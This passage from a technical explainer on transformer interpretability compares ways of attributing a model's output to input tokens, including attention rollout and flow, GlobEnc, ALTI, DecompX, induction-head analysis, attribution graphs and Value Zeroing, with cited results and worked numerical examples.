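| BERT-base, 11 | "highway" | "highway" elsewhere in the text |
| GPT-2, 1 | "stud" | "ies" |
| GPT-2, 3 | "rather" | "than" |

Many of the strengthened pairs are pieces of the same word or words in the same phrase or name, though the pairs in GPT-2's last layers rarely have an obvious relation. Frequent co-occurrence does not explain the pattern, since in BERT-base the correlation between a pair's increase and how strongly its two words are associated in Wikipedia was only 0.06 to 0.14. The classification into types is less certain because one researcher assigned all the labels, and only for the top 50 pairs in each layer.

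### How much of the change remains

The model adds the network's output to the vector that entered it, which still holds the old mixture. In most layers of BERT-base and GPT-2, this vector is more than twice as long as the output, so the sum stays close to the old map. The difference in length is smaller in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the network changes the map most. (A formula in the paper's appendix adds back only the reading position's own share, although the old vector contains shares from all tokens. This is probably a slip.)

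Normalisation then undoes more of the change. The feed-forward network produces very large values in a few dimensions, and the learned scale γ tends to be small in those dimensions. In the BERT-base layers with large effects, the correlation between γ and the average size of the output was between −0.45 and −0.78. The correlation was much weaker in RoBERTa-large, at −0.02 to −0.28, although rank correlations there were stronger.

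When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest γ (seven in each model), the feed-forward network's effect on the attention map fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. They suggest that these dimensions signal possible changes in context, which normalisation usually suppresses, and that the layer's processing may be partly redundant.

But a few very large entries can dominate a Euclidean norm without mattering much to later layers, as the previous section showed for massive activations. The network may have changed the mixture in GPT-2 very little in the first place, and most of the 0.15 may come from how the maps measure length. The published comparisons do not distinguish between these explanations. In GPT-2, a pre-norm model, the large entries also remain in the residual stream, where a later component with a different γ can still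 use them.

### Other ways to divide the credit

A token can affect the output and still receive zero credit. In the pair 3 and −4, removing the second token would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 3. Its credit is zero because the method compares the output with a baseline where both inputs are absent, and the baseline output is also 0.

For a baseline with inputs s_j⁰ that sum to s⁰, the credit becomes

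(s_j − s_j⁰) × (g(s) − g(s⁰)) / (s − s⁰)

If the baseline keeps the first token's contribution of 3 and sets only the second token's to zero, the second token's credit is −3. Shapley values, a method from game theory, instead average the effect of adding a token over every order in which the tokens could be added. They give the first token 1.5 and the second −1.5.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on ten short texts in BERT-tiny, the smallest of their models, and found similar changes in the maps with both methods. A larger comparison was impractical because Shapley values took more than 15 minutes to compute for a text of 15 tokens, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

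Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) tested baselines more directly in *LIG*, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences. They calculated each token's contribution to a layer's output in one step, and then in two steps, first through attention and then through the rest of the layer. For the second of the two steps, they tried a baseline of zero and a baseline equal to the attention output when every token is replaced by the reading token. This choice changed the distance between the one-step and two-step results by at most about 0.001, and the choice of baseline for the attention step mattered more.

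This only partly supports the zero baseline. Suzuki and colleagues report just these two baselines for the second stage, and their test measures whether two calculations agree, not whether either identifies the tokens that affect the output. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that users usually have no known right answer to guide their choice of baseline, and that a poor choice has greatly reduced the quality of explanations in computer vision.

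### Gated networks and larger models

Many current models, including Llama 3, use a gated feed-forward network called SwiGLU. Each of its neurons computes two sums from the incoming vector, a gate input a and a second input c, and multiplies them after applying an activation function to the first:

output = Swish(a) × c, with Swish(a) = a × sigmoid(a)

Kobayashi and colleagues state that their method also covers SwiGLU. Integrated gradients still apply, but the single ratio g(s)/s does not, because a token can contribute to either of SwiGLU's two input sums. Suppose token A adds 4 to the gate input and nothing to the second input, while token B adds 1 to the second input and nothing to the gate. With a ReLU gate for simplicity, the output is 4, and integrated gradients credit each token with 2.

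In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) holds the gate at its value in the run, which credits B with the whole 4 and A with nothing, although A opened the gate. The method also fixes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, so the entire model becomes a sum of one matrix per input token. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this sum reproduced the final vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision, and the method runs on models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. But the matrices hold only for the exact text that produced them. Like an analysis with frozen attention patterns, they attribute what passed through the gates to the input tokens but don't explain why the gates opened.

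Kobayashi and colleagues considered their calculation too computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters. The exact solution makes numerical integration unnecessary in networks without gates, but a full map still requires a vector for every pair of positions. Several studies of larger models instead compare the whole output of attention layers with that of feed-forward layers.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) measured how much the attention and feed-forward layers in GPT-Neo 2.7B each contributed along the direction of the final vector, using the same formula as a contribution weight. The two contributed about equally in the first 20 layers, and the feed-forward layers contributed more after that. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) compared the strength of the attention and feed-forward terms in three pretrained models. They were often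 similar, and in some layers the feed-forward term was large enough that it might dominate under the paper's theory. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

However, a large output does not always have a large effect on a particular decision. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) replaced the outputs of single layers at the last position of a prompt and measured the effect on the model's preference between two answers. The largest effect of a feed-forward layer was 0.131, compared with 0.308 for an attention layer. The feed-forward layers mostly strengthened the answer that attention had already favoured.

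### Knowledge from the weights

Reweighting is only part of what a feed-forward network does. Its output can also be written as a sum over neurons:

FF(x) = Σ_k a_k d_k + b_2

where a_k is the activation of neuron k and d_k is its output vector. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, describe the common reading of this formula, in which the network is a memory. The neuron's input weights detect a pattern, and d_k supplies what the model has learned to associate with it. The vector d_k belongs to the trained model and is the same for every text.

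A token-to-token map has no cell for information that the feed-forward network adds. In one example from Kobayashi and colleagues, BERT-base is given "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a masked word, and the feed-forward network in layer 12 strengthens the contribution from "Tokyo" to the masked position. The word "Japan" appears nowhere in the text. If a neuron responds to "Tokyo" by writing "Japan", the map correctly identifies "Tokyo" as the trigger but makes the fact appear to come from that word.

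Golden's decomposition has the same limitation, because it divides the whole output among the input tokens. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the output directions of the decomposition's matrices correspond partly to words about the Golden Gate Bridge, which the text does not name. The matrices reflect this association because the model learned it in training and stored it in its weights.

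*ICR Probe* (2025) claims that attention only redistributes information already in the context, while feed-forward networks add knowledge stored in the model's parameters. This distinction is too strict, because W_OV also consists of learned weights, and an attention head that maps countries to their capitals adds stored knowledge too.

One remedy is to list the feed-forward network's output as a separate source. According to Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit, a method for attributing predictions to tokens, does this for every feed-forward layer at the last position. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also counts feed-forward outputs at earlier positions, since attention in later layers can carry them to the last position. This doesn't apply to the final layer, because no attention layer follows it.

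Knittel and Pfister go further and list every earlier neuron separately. They split a neuron's input among the embeddings, the attention outputs and the neurons below it, and score each source by

(w · u)² × Var(c)

where u is the vector the source writes and c is how strongly it writes it after normalisation. In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5, a small subset of sources was enough to preserve a neuron's activation closely when they fixed all the others at their average values. A source that always writes the same amount scores zero, however large the amount is, because the score measures variation between inputs. The method can identify an earlier neuron as the trigger for a later one, but finding the words that activated the earlier neuron requires tracing back through the layers below.

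## Following contributions across layers

By layer 10 of BERT, the residual stream at "nurse" holds information from many other words. A high weight in the "nurse" column of an attention map therefore shows attention between positions, but not which input words the attending position draws on. Attributing the information to input tokens requires tracing it back through all the layers below. Attention between positions matches attribution to input tokens only in the first layer.

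Attention weights can diverge from words' influence on the prediction as early as the second layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They compared these scores with the attention weights of the classification token, from which the model makes its prediction. The rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, 0.10 in layer 2 and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other four layers.

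### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two corrections that need only the attention maps. Both average the maps of a layer's heads into a single map A and assume that the residual connection supplies half of each position's new content:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

The identity matrix I, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, represents the old content that stays in place. Attention rollout multiplies these adjusted maps over all L layers:

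R = Â_L Â_(L−1) … Â_1

Row i of R estimates how much of each input token is present at position i in the top layer. For each token, the matrix product multiplies the shares along every path from position i down to that token, then adds up the results.

Suppose that in layer 1, position 2 attends only to position 1, and position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 attends only to position 2. For position 3, rollout gives 0.5 to token 3 and 0.25 each to tokens 2 and 1, although the layer 2 map has no link from position 3 to position 1.

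Attention flow treats the same shares as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and calculates the most that could flow from position 3 to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in this example every token gets 0.5. The scores don't have to sum to 1, because the method calculates each token's maximum separately.

On 2,000 sentences, both methods agreed better than the last layer's attention map with two other measures of a word's importance:

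| Method | Rank correlation with replacing words | Rank correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The improvement did not carry over to a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge film reviews, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The scores also have no sign. In a sentence beginning "the article on ... large systems", rollout and flow both gave high scores to "article" and "systems", though only "article" should determine the verb.

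Flow's running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left it out of its experiments. The paper also objected that Abnar and Zuidema had tested neither method on a benchmark where the important words are known independently of the model.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour the first tokens in a decoder, where positions can't see later ones. In rollout, the first position can draw only on itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Attention sinks make this worse because they direct even more attention to the first token, which gets 71% on average in Llama-3.1-8B. If every position gave it that much in every layer, rollout would move 35.5% of the remaining share to the first token per layer, leaving it with 99.5% of the total after 12 layers. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the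 number of positions each position can see, but this would not remove the effect of a sink.

### Twelve layers of an assumed split

Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection matters more with every layer. In the running example, it put context mixing at 45%, while the measured vectors put it at 19%. Suppose that each figure held in all 12 layers of a model. The path that never leaves a position then keeps

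0.55¹² ≈ 0.08% of the original token at 45% mixing

0.81¹² ≈ 8% at 19% mixing

An error of a factor of two or so in one layer becomes a factor of about a hundred at the top.

This calculation multiplies shares as if they were probabilities, but vectors added at different layers can cancel. Suppose a position holds (0, 4) and context adds (1, 0). By length, the position has kept 80% of its content. The next layer adds (−1, 0) from context, and the position again keeps about 80%. Multiplying the two gives 64%, even though the vector is back at (0, 4). The 8% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a word remains. Ferrando and colleagues note that Brunner and colleagues found heavy mixing with a gradient-based measure, but could still identify the original token from later layers with high accuracy using a learned linear map.

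### Better numbers within each layer

Two methods from 2022 kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the attention weights. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumptions that a weight measures a contribution and that the residual connection always supplies half of the output. Each cell of its map holds the length of the vector that token j contributes to position i, after the residual connections and both of the layer's normalisations. The map leaves out the feed-forward network's output, except for its effect on the divisor of the second normalisation.

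They tested each ingredient on versions of BERT-base fine-tuned for classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). For each test, they multiplied the maps of all layers together. The table gives the rank correlation between the result and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance.

| Contents of each map | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
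|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, equal split | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured split | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, equal split | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Measuring the residual connection helps a great deal, whether the maps contain weights or norms. Multiplying the maps matters too, since on film reviews the map of the last layer alone reached only 0.41.

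Adding the first normalisation without the second destroys the agreement. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few dimensions have extreme learned scales in both normalisations, but in opposite directions, and they suspect that the second partly cancels the first. A map that includes only the first normalisation therefore measures vectors while those few dimensions dominate their length.

Ferrando and colleagues dropped the assumption that length measures a contribution. Their method, ALTI, fills each cell with the score described earlier, which depends on how close a token's vector lies to the output of the attention block. Multiplying the maps then works as in rollout. They also used a stricter test than agreement with gradients. They removed the words that each method ranked highest, up to half of the text, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. In a second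 test, they kept only those words, and a good ranking should then leave the probability almost unchanged. For BERT on film reviews, the average falls were:

| Method | Top words removed (higher is better) | Only top words kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 |

Most of ALTI's advantage comes from comparing each vector with the output. Replacing the Manhattan distance with the Euclidean distance lowered the first score only from 0.317 to 0.300, while a version that used norms scored 0.134. The choice of distance mattered more in RoBERTa, where the Manhattan version scored 0.269 and the Euclidean version 0.230.

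ALTI stops after the first normalisation, the point where the norms failed, and adding the second normalisation made a negligible difference. This suggests that the problem in the GlobEnc experiments was using length as the measure there, rather than leaving out a component. ALTI's scores were also more consistent across ten BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights.

### Carrying vectors instead of numbers

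Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all reduce the link between two positions to one number per layer before they combine the layers, so information about which part of a vector came from which token is lost. Suppose that after layer 1, position 2 holds (3, 1), made up of (3, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B. By length, A contributes 75% and B 25%. If a head in layer 2 reads only the second entry, everything it takes from position 2 comes from B, but multiplying the shares would still attribute three quarters of it to A.

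DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this by keeping a separate vector for every input token at every position:

x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k)

Here x_(i←k) is the part of position i's vector that comes from input token k. The next attention layer turns these parts into

Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_(j←k) W_OV^h

so token k can reach position i through any intermediate position j, and each part passes through the same matrices as the whole. Normalisation and the feed-forward network act on the parts as in the previous two sections, with their divisors and ratios fixed at the values from the run. Biases belong to no token. DecompX divides each one among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's part, which is a choice rather than a derivation.

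The parts finally pass through the classifier on top of BERT. Each token gets a positive or negative number for every class, and the numbers for a class add up to its score. The earlier methods stop at the classification token's last vector, so their scores are the same for every class. In one MNLI example, they highlighted the words "or bolted", which counted towards "contradiction" although the model had answered "entailment".

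Modarressi and colleagues tested the methods by replacing the highest-ranked words with mask tokens. These are the average falls in the predicted class's probability for BERT-base (QNLI is a question-answering task):

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
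| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The numbers aren't comparable with those from the ALTI paper, because the two tests remove words differently. Part of DecompX's lead comes from including the classifier, which GlobEnc and ALTI ignore. Leaving it out lowered DecompX's score more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases. But carrying vectors also helps by itself. With all three left out, DecompX still scored higher than a version of GlobEnc that included the feed-forward networks.

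This method takes a lot of memory. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs of positions and input tokens, and with vectors of 4,096 entries that makes about 4 billion numbers per layer, or half as many in a decoder. Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test GPT-2. If only one class score matters, a single backward pass takes less memory. With the attention weights, divisors and ratios held constant, the score is linear in the input vectors, so the backward pass gives the same numbers, apart from the treatment of biases.

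DecompX still holds the attention weights constant, so it gives no credit to a token that affected a head's attention weights but contributed nothing to the value vectors they were applied to.

### How heads combine

Heads influence one another because each reads a residual stream to which earlier heads have written. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to whether the earlier output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. Let x_i be the embedding at position i and o_i what a first-layer head adds there. Ignoring normalisation and the division by √d′, a second-layer head computes the score

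(x_i + o_i) W_QK (x_j + o_j)ᵀ = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ + o_i W_QK x_jᵀ + x_i W_QK o_jᵀ + o_i W_QK o_jᵀ

The first term depends only on the tokens at the two positions. The second is Q-composition, in which the first head's output changes the later head's query. The third is K-composition, in which that output changes the key at position j, and the fourth combines both. The S-inhibition heads in the task with "Mary" and "John" are an example of Q-composition, since their output changes the name movers' queries.

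V-composition changes what a head passes on. With A¹ and A² as the attention maps of the two heads, the second head moves what the first has moved:

A² (A¹ X W_OV¹) W_OV² = (A² A¹) X (W_OV¹ W_OV²)

The right-hand side has the form of a single head with attention map A²A¹ and its own output-value matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back, though neither head's map shows that link. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and the other to the previous clause, the virtual head can attend to the previous clause's subject. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs across different layers, and each pair could act as a virtual head.

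Rollout leaves out the W_OV¹ W_OV² factor in this formula. The product of two averaged maps is the average of A²A¹ over all pairs of heads, so rollout counts every virtual head equally, even when that factor is close to zero because the second head doesn't read the directions the first one writes to.

To test how much virtual heads matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model without feed-forward layers and recorded its attention maps. They then ran it again with these maps fixed. This time they saved the heads' outputs instead of adding them to the residual stream, so every head read only the embeddings. In a third run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. This run included each head's own contribution but no virtual heads, and its loss was close to that of the full model. Virtual heads did little in this model, though Elhage and colleagues expect them to matter more in larger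 ones.

### The induction head

K-composition mattered much more in the same model. It produced what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". When "Durs" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the logit for "ley" as the next token.

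The head can't find "ley" from the token itself, because nothing about "ley" matches a query from "Durs". It needs two steps:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at the position of "ley" attends to "Durs" and writes information about it into the stream there.
2. In layer 2, the induction head at the second "Durs" looks for a position whose key holds "Durs". It finds the one where "ley" stands, and its output-value circuit copies "ley".

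The third term in the formula, x_i W_QK o_jᵀ, produces the match. The vector o_j encodes the token before position j, so the term is large when that token equals the one at position i. If no earlier copy exists, the head attends to the first token and writes almost nothing.

If this account is right, an induction head should work on any repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues found that the heads did continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The account also implies that one matrix should match tokens with themselves and another should copy them. As predicted, both matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software error that had hidden some of the composition. Two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens, so the mechanism is slightly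 more complex than the two steps above.

Neither map reveals this mechanism. The first-layer map shows a head that attends to the previous token everywhere, but not that the link from "ley" to "Durs" will matter later. The second-layer map shows a link from "Durs" to "ley", the source of the copied token, but not what made the head attend there.

Attribution with fixed attention weights has the same gap. Suppose the induction head gives "ley" a weight of 0.9, and a weight of 1 would add 5 to the logit for "ley". The method credits "ley" with all 4.5 and the first "Durs" with nothing. But if another name replaced the first "Durs", the key would no longer match and most of the 4.5 would disappear. Ordinary gradients include the route through the keys, but the gradient along that route can be close to zero. The slope of an attention weight α with respect to its score is α(1 − α), which is 0.0099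 when α is 0.99. Elhage and colleagues point out that as an induction head's attention weight approaches 1, a gradient gives less credit to the token that guided the attention.

### Tracing with fixed attention

Methods for larger language models mostly draw a graph of the computation for one prediction and delete the unimportant parts. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use the residual stream at each position and layer as the graph's nodes. The edges represent attention heads, feed-forward layers and residual connections. The method starts at the final vector of the last position, scores each incoming edge by how close the vector it contributes is to the node's vector, as in ALTI, and keeps the edges that score above a threshold. It then repeats this for every node it reaches.

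This takes a single run of the model. For 50 examples of the task with "Mary" and "John", it took 5 seconds, while ACDC, an automatic method that replaces activations one at a time, took 8 minutes. The routes consisted mostly of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, plus several that are active regardless of the sentence. In Llama 2 7B, heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a word were important in general, while other components were active mainly in code or in languages other than English.

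Ferrando and Voita treat attention weights as "prediction-specific constants", so a route does not show why a head attended where it did. A head that shapes a later query can still appear, because it writes to the residual stream at a node on the route, but its score reflects how much it writes there, regardless of how later heads use it. The decision to keep each edge is also local, so a large addition to the stream passes the threshold even if no later component reads it. The score sets negative values to zero, so vectors that oppose the output tend to drop out.

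Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025, use features as nodes. The method first builds a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the feed-forward layers. The transcoder is a separately trained network with only a few features active at a time, each of which reads the stream at one layer and can write to every later layer. For a given prompt, the method then fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values. Everything between features is then linear, so the method can calculate each feature's influence on a later one exactly, as a single number. The graph also has nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. *Circuit Tracing* applied this method to an 18-layer language model.

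A graph built from features can show intermediate steps that input tokens can't, such as a fact the model has retrieved from its weights. But the links between positions pass through fixed attention maps. In the "Dursley" example, the graph would show a feature for "ley" raising the logit of "ley" through the induction head, but it would not show how the first "Durs" led the head to attend to that position. When the hard part of a task is finding the right position to attend to, every link in the graph can be correct while most of the explanation is missing.

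### Explaining where the heads looked

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues addressed this omission with a method that divides an attention score among pairs of query and key features. When a link in an attribution graph passes through a head, the graph can also show which of these features made the head attend. For an induction head, one would expect a feature for "Durs" in the query and one for "the previous token is Durs" in the key. The graph can trace the key feature back to the first occurrence of "Durs".

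In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) take cases where a head attends strongly from one position to another. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions in the residual stream, needed for that strong attention. The softmax complicates this because each attention weight depends on all the scores. Franco and Crovella therefore replace it with a linear quantity that compares a position's score with the average score of the other positions, so that each earlier component's effect is a separate term.

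The replacement works in one direction only. If a position gets more than an equal share of the attention, its score must be above the average of the others, but a score above that average does not guarantee more than an equal share. With scores of 2, 5 and −5, the first position is 2 above the average of the other two and still gets less than 5% of the attention. The quantity is therefore useful for explaining attention already observed, but not for predicting it.

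*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole circuits with an improved method called ACC++. It traces heads' attention back to the earlier components that caused it, and labels each link with the low-dimensional signal that passed along it. Like information flow routes, ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no replacement network, but it traces the causes of heads' attention rather than the content they read.

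Combining the two kinds of tracing raises the question of how to divide credit for a product, much as gated feed-forward networks do, because a head's output is an attention weight multiplied by a value vector. In the "Dursley" example, most of the 4.5 disappears without the first "Durs", which guided the attention, and all of it disappears without "ley", which supplied the value. Crediting each token with the amount lost when it is removed counts nearly twice the actual contribution, and dividing the credit equally is a convention. Using separate links for guiding attention and supplying content avoids the choice, but the numbers on those links no longer add up to the logit.

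## Testing the measures by intervention

Attention weights, norms and contribution weights all describe a computation that the model has already completed. To test whether they identify the tokens the model depends on, researchers remove a token's contribution, run the model again and measure what changes. A good measure gives its highest scores to the tokens whose removal changes the result most. But different ways of removing a contribution can lead to different conclusions.

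### Three ways to remove a token

Blocking attention to a token sets its score to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero and the softmax redistributes its original weight among the other tokens. Zeroing sets the token's value vector to zero but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Averaging replaces the value vector with an average over several positions or texts, so the head still receives input from that position.

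In the running example, position 3 reads from three positions with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how far each intervention moves the head's output, using the average of the three projected value vectors in the last column:

| Position removed | Blocking | Zeroing | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Blocking gives the same ranking of positions as attention weights, zeroing gives the same ranking as norms, and averaging gives the same ranking as contribution weights. Zeroing and norms agree in every head, because zeroing token j removes exactly α_ij f(x_j) from the output. The other two matches are coincidences of these numbers, but the choice of intervention alone can still decide which measure looks best.

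### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, turned zeroing into a measure of its own. Value Zeroing calculates how much position i depends on token j in one layer:

1. Run the model as usual and keep the vectors that enter the layer.
2. Set the value vector of token j to zero in every head, leaving the queries and keys alone.
3. Compute the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, the normalisations and the feed-forward network.
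4. Take the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the new vector at position i and the original one.

Repeating this for every token fills a table with the same layout as an attention map. Mohebbi and colleagues decided against removing the token from the layer's input because this would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention weights. Their method doesn't need to approximate the feed-forward network, but it has to recompute the layer once for each token.

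If the old vector at position 3 is again (3, 1), and we leave out normalisation and the feed-forward network, Value Zeroing gives 86% of the total score to position 3 and about 7% to each of the others. Position 2 gets so little because its contribution points in the same direction as the old vector, and cosine distance ignores length. The scores also exaggerate differences, because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. Zeroing position 3 turns the vector by 3.7 degrees, compared with 1.1 degrees for either of the others, but position 3 scores about twelve times as high.

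The measure was tested on sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts in which one word, the cue, determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", "do" was masked, and the model had to choose between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends only on the cue, "pictures". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, and in 99% after fine-tuning on half of the 4,276 sentences, so it must use the cue somewhere.

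The first test measured the share of the masked position's total score that each method gave to the cue. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other attention-based and norm-based measures did in every layer. Attention weights did worse than random scores. Norms did much better than weights, but adding the residual connection and normalisation to them made BERT appear to barely use the cue.

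Part of that failure comes from the scoring. The residual term counts only toward the masked position's own cell, so including it lowers every other token's share. Value Zeroing leaves the residual in place but doesn't count it. Mohebbi and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that the old vector already holds context from earlier layers, so a large residual doesn't mean the model ignores context. Squaring the angles could also have inflated the cue's share, but Value Zeroing did just as well when they scored only the ranking of the tokens, and Euclidean distance gave the same pattern.

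For the second test, they trained a classifier on each layer's vector at the masked position to tell whether the missing word was singular or plural. They measured its success by compression, the factor by which the vectors shorten a description of the labels. A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help. In the fine-tuned model, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing also gave the cue higher scores in these two layers.

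For the third test, they replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the fall in the correct answer's probability. They compared these falls with each method's scores, which they combined across layers by attention rollout. These are the rank correlations from the second and third tests, with the value for the pre-trained model first and the fine-tuned model second:

| Method | With compression in each layer | With the effect of replacing words |
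|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07, −0.02 | −0.01, 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.14 |
| Norms with residual | −0.35, −0.24 | 0.03, −0.05 |
| Norms with residual and normalisation | 0.12, 0.17 | −0.08, −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01, −0.12 | −0.01, −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01, −0.12 | 0.17, 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.31 |

The attention weights in the last column are ordinary attention rollout, which did slightly worse than random scores. Value Zeroing comes first in both tests, but the evidence from the second is weak. BERT has only 12 layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. Compression also rises steadily with depth, because information about the cue accumulates in the residual stream, so any method that scores the cue higher in later layers will do well. Gradient-based methods, which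 scored it highest in early layers, had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00. Comparing the cue's score with the gain in compression at each layer would have been a better test.

The third test is closer to what users want from an explanation, but even there the best correlation is only 0.31.

### Gender cues and spoken French

A zero vector is an artificial input, so it helps to compare zeroing with a more natural replacement. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) did this in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, using short biographies with two to six cues to a person's gender, such as a first name, "actor" or "she". They asked BERT and GPT-2 to predict the last pronoun and kept only texts where the model got the gender right.

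According to Value Zeroing, BERT drew mainly on the first cue when forming its vector for the pronoun, while GPT-2 drew mainly on the last. Attention weights and rollout showed no clear pattern in either model. Norms agreed with Value Zeroing in BERT, the only model for which Amirzadeh and colleagues calculated them.

They then ran each model on a copy of the text with all the cues reversed, so that "actor" became "actress". They inserted value vectors from this run into the original run, one at a time. The attention weights in that layer stayed the same, and each new vector was one the model itself had produced. This time they measured the fall in the correct pronoun's probability. BERT again relied most on the first cue and GPT-2 on the later ones. In texts with only two cues, a first name and a surname, GPT-2 instead relied more on the first name, which makes sense because surnames seldom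 indicate gender.

The agreement suggests that the difference between the two models isn't just a result of using zeros. But the inserted vector comes from a text where every cue is reversed. After the first layer, it may hold information from several cues, so we can't attribute its effect to the word at that position alone.

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, applied the method to speech recognition. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a model that transcribes "les livres" has to infer the plural from the cue word "les". They analysed 1,000 recordings that all their models had transcribed correctly. The model divides the audio into short frames, about 19 per spoken word, so they zeroed the value vectors of all the cue word's frames together.

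In XLSR-53, a model with only an encoder, the cue contributed most in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. A classifier that predicted the word's grammatical number from its vector also became much more accurate around layer 10. In Whisper, which has an encoder and a decoder, the spoken cue contributed little, and the decoder relied on the written "les" it had just produced. Attention weights were nearly uniform and showed none of this, while norms mostly agreed with Value Zeroing.

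Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues also tested this account by removing the cue from the input. Silencing the cue in the audio made the encoder-only models much less confident in the target word but had little effect on Whisper. Replacing the written cue in Whisper's decoder with an unknown token sharply reduced its confidence. In this case, removing the cue confirmed what Value Zeroing had indicated, without changing the value vectors directly.

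### Removing value vectors from larger models

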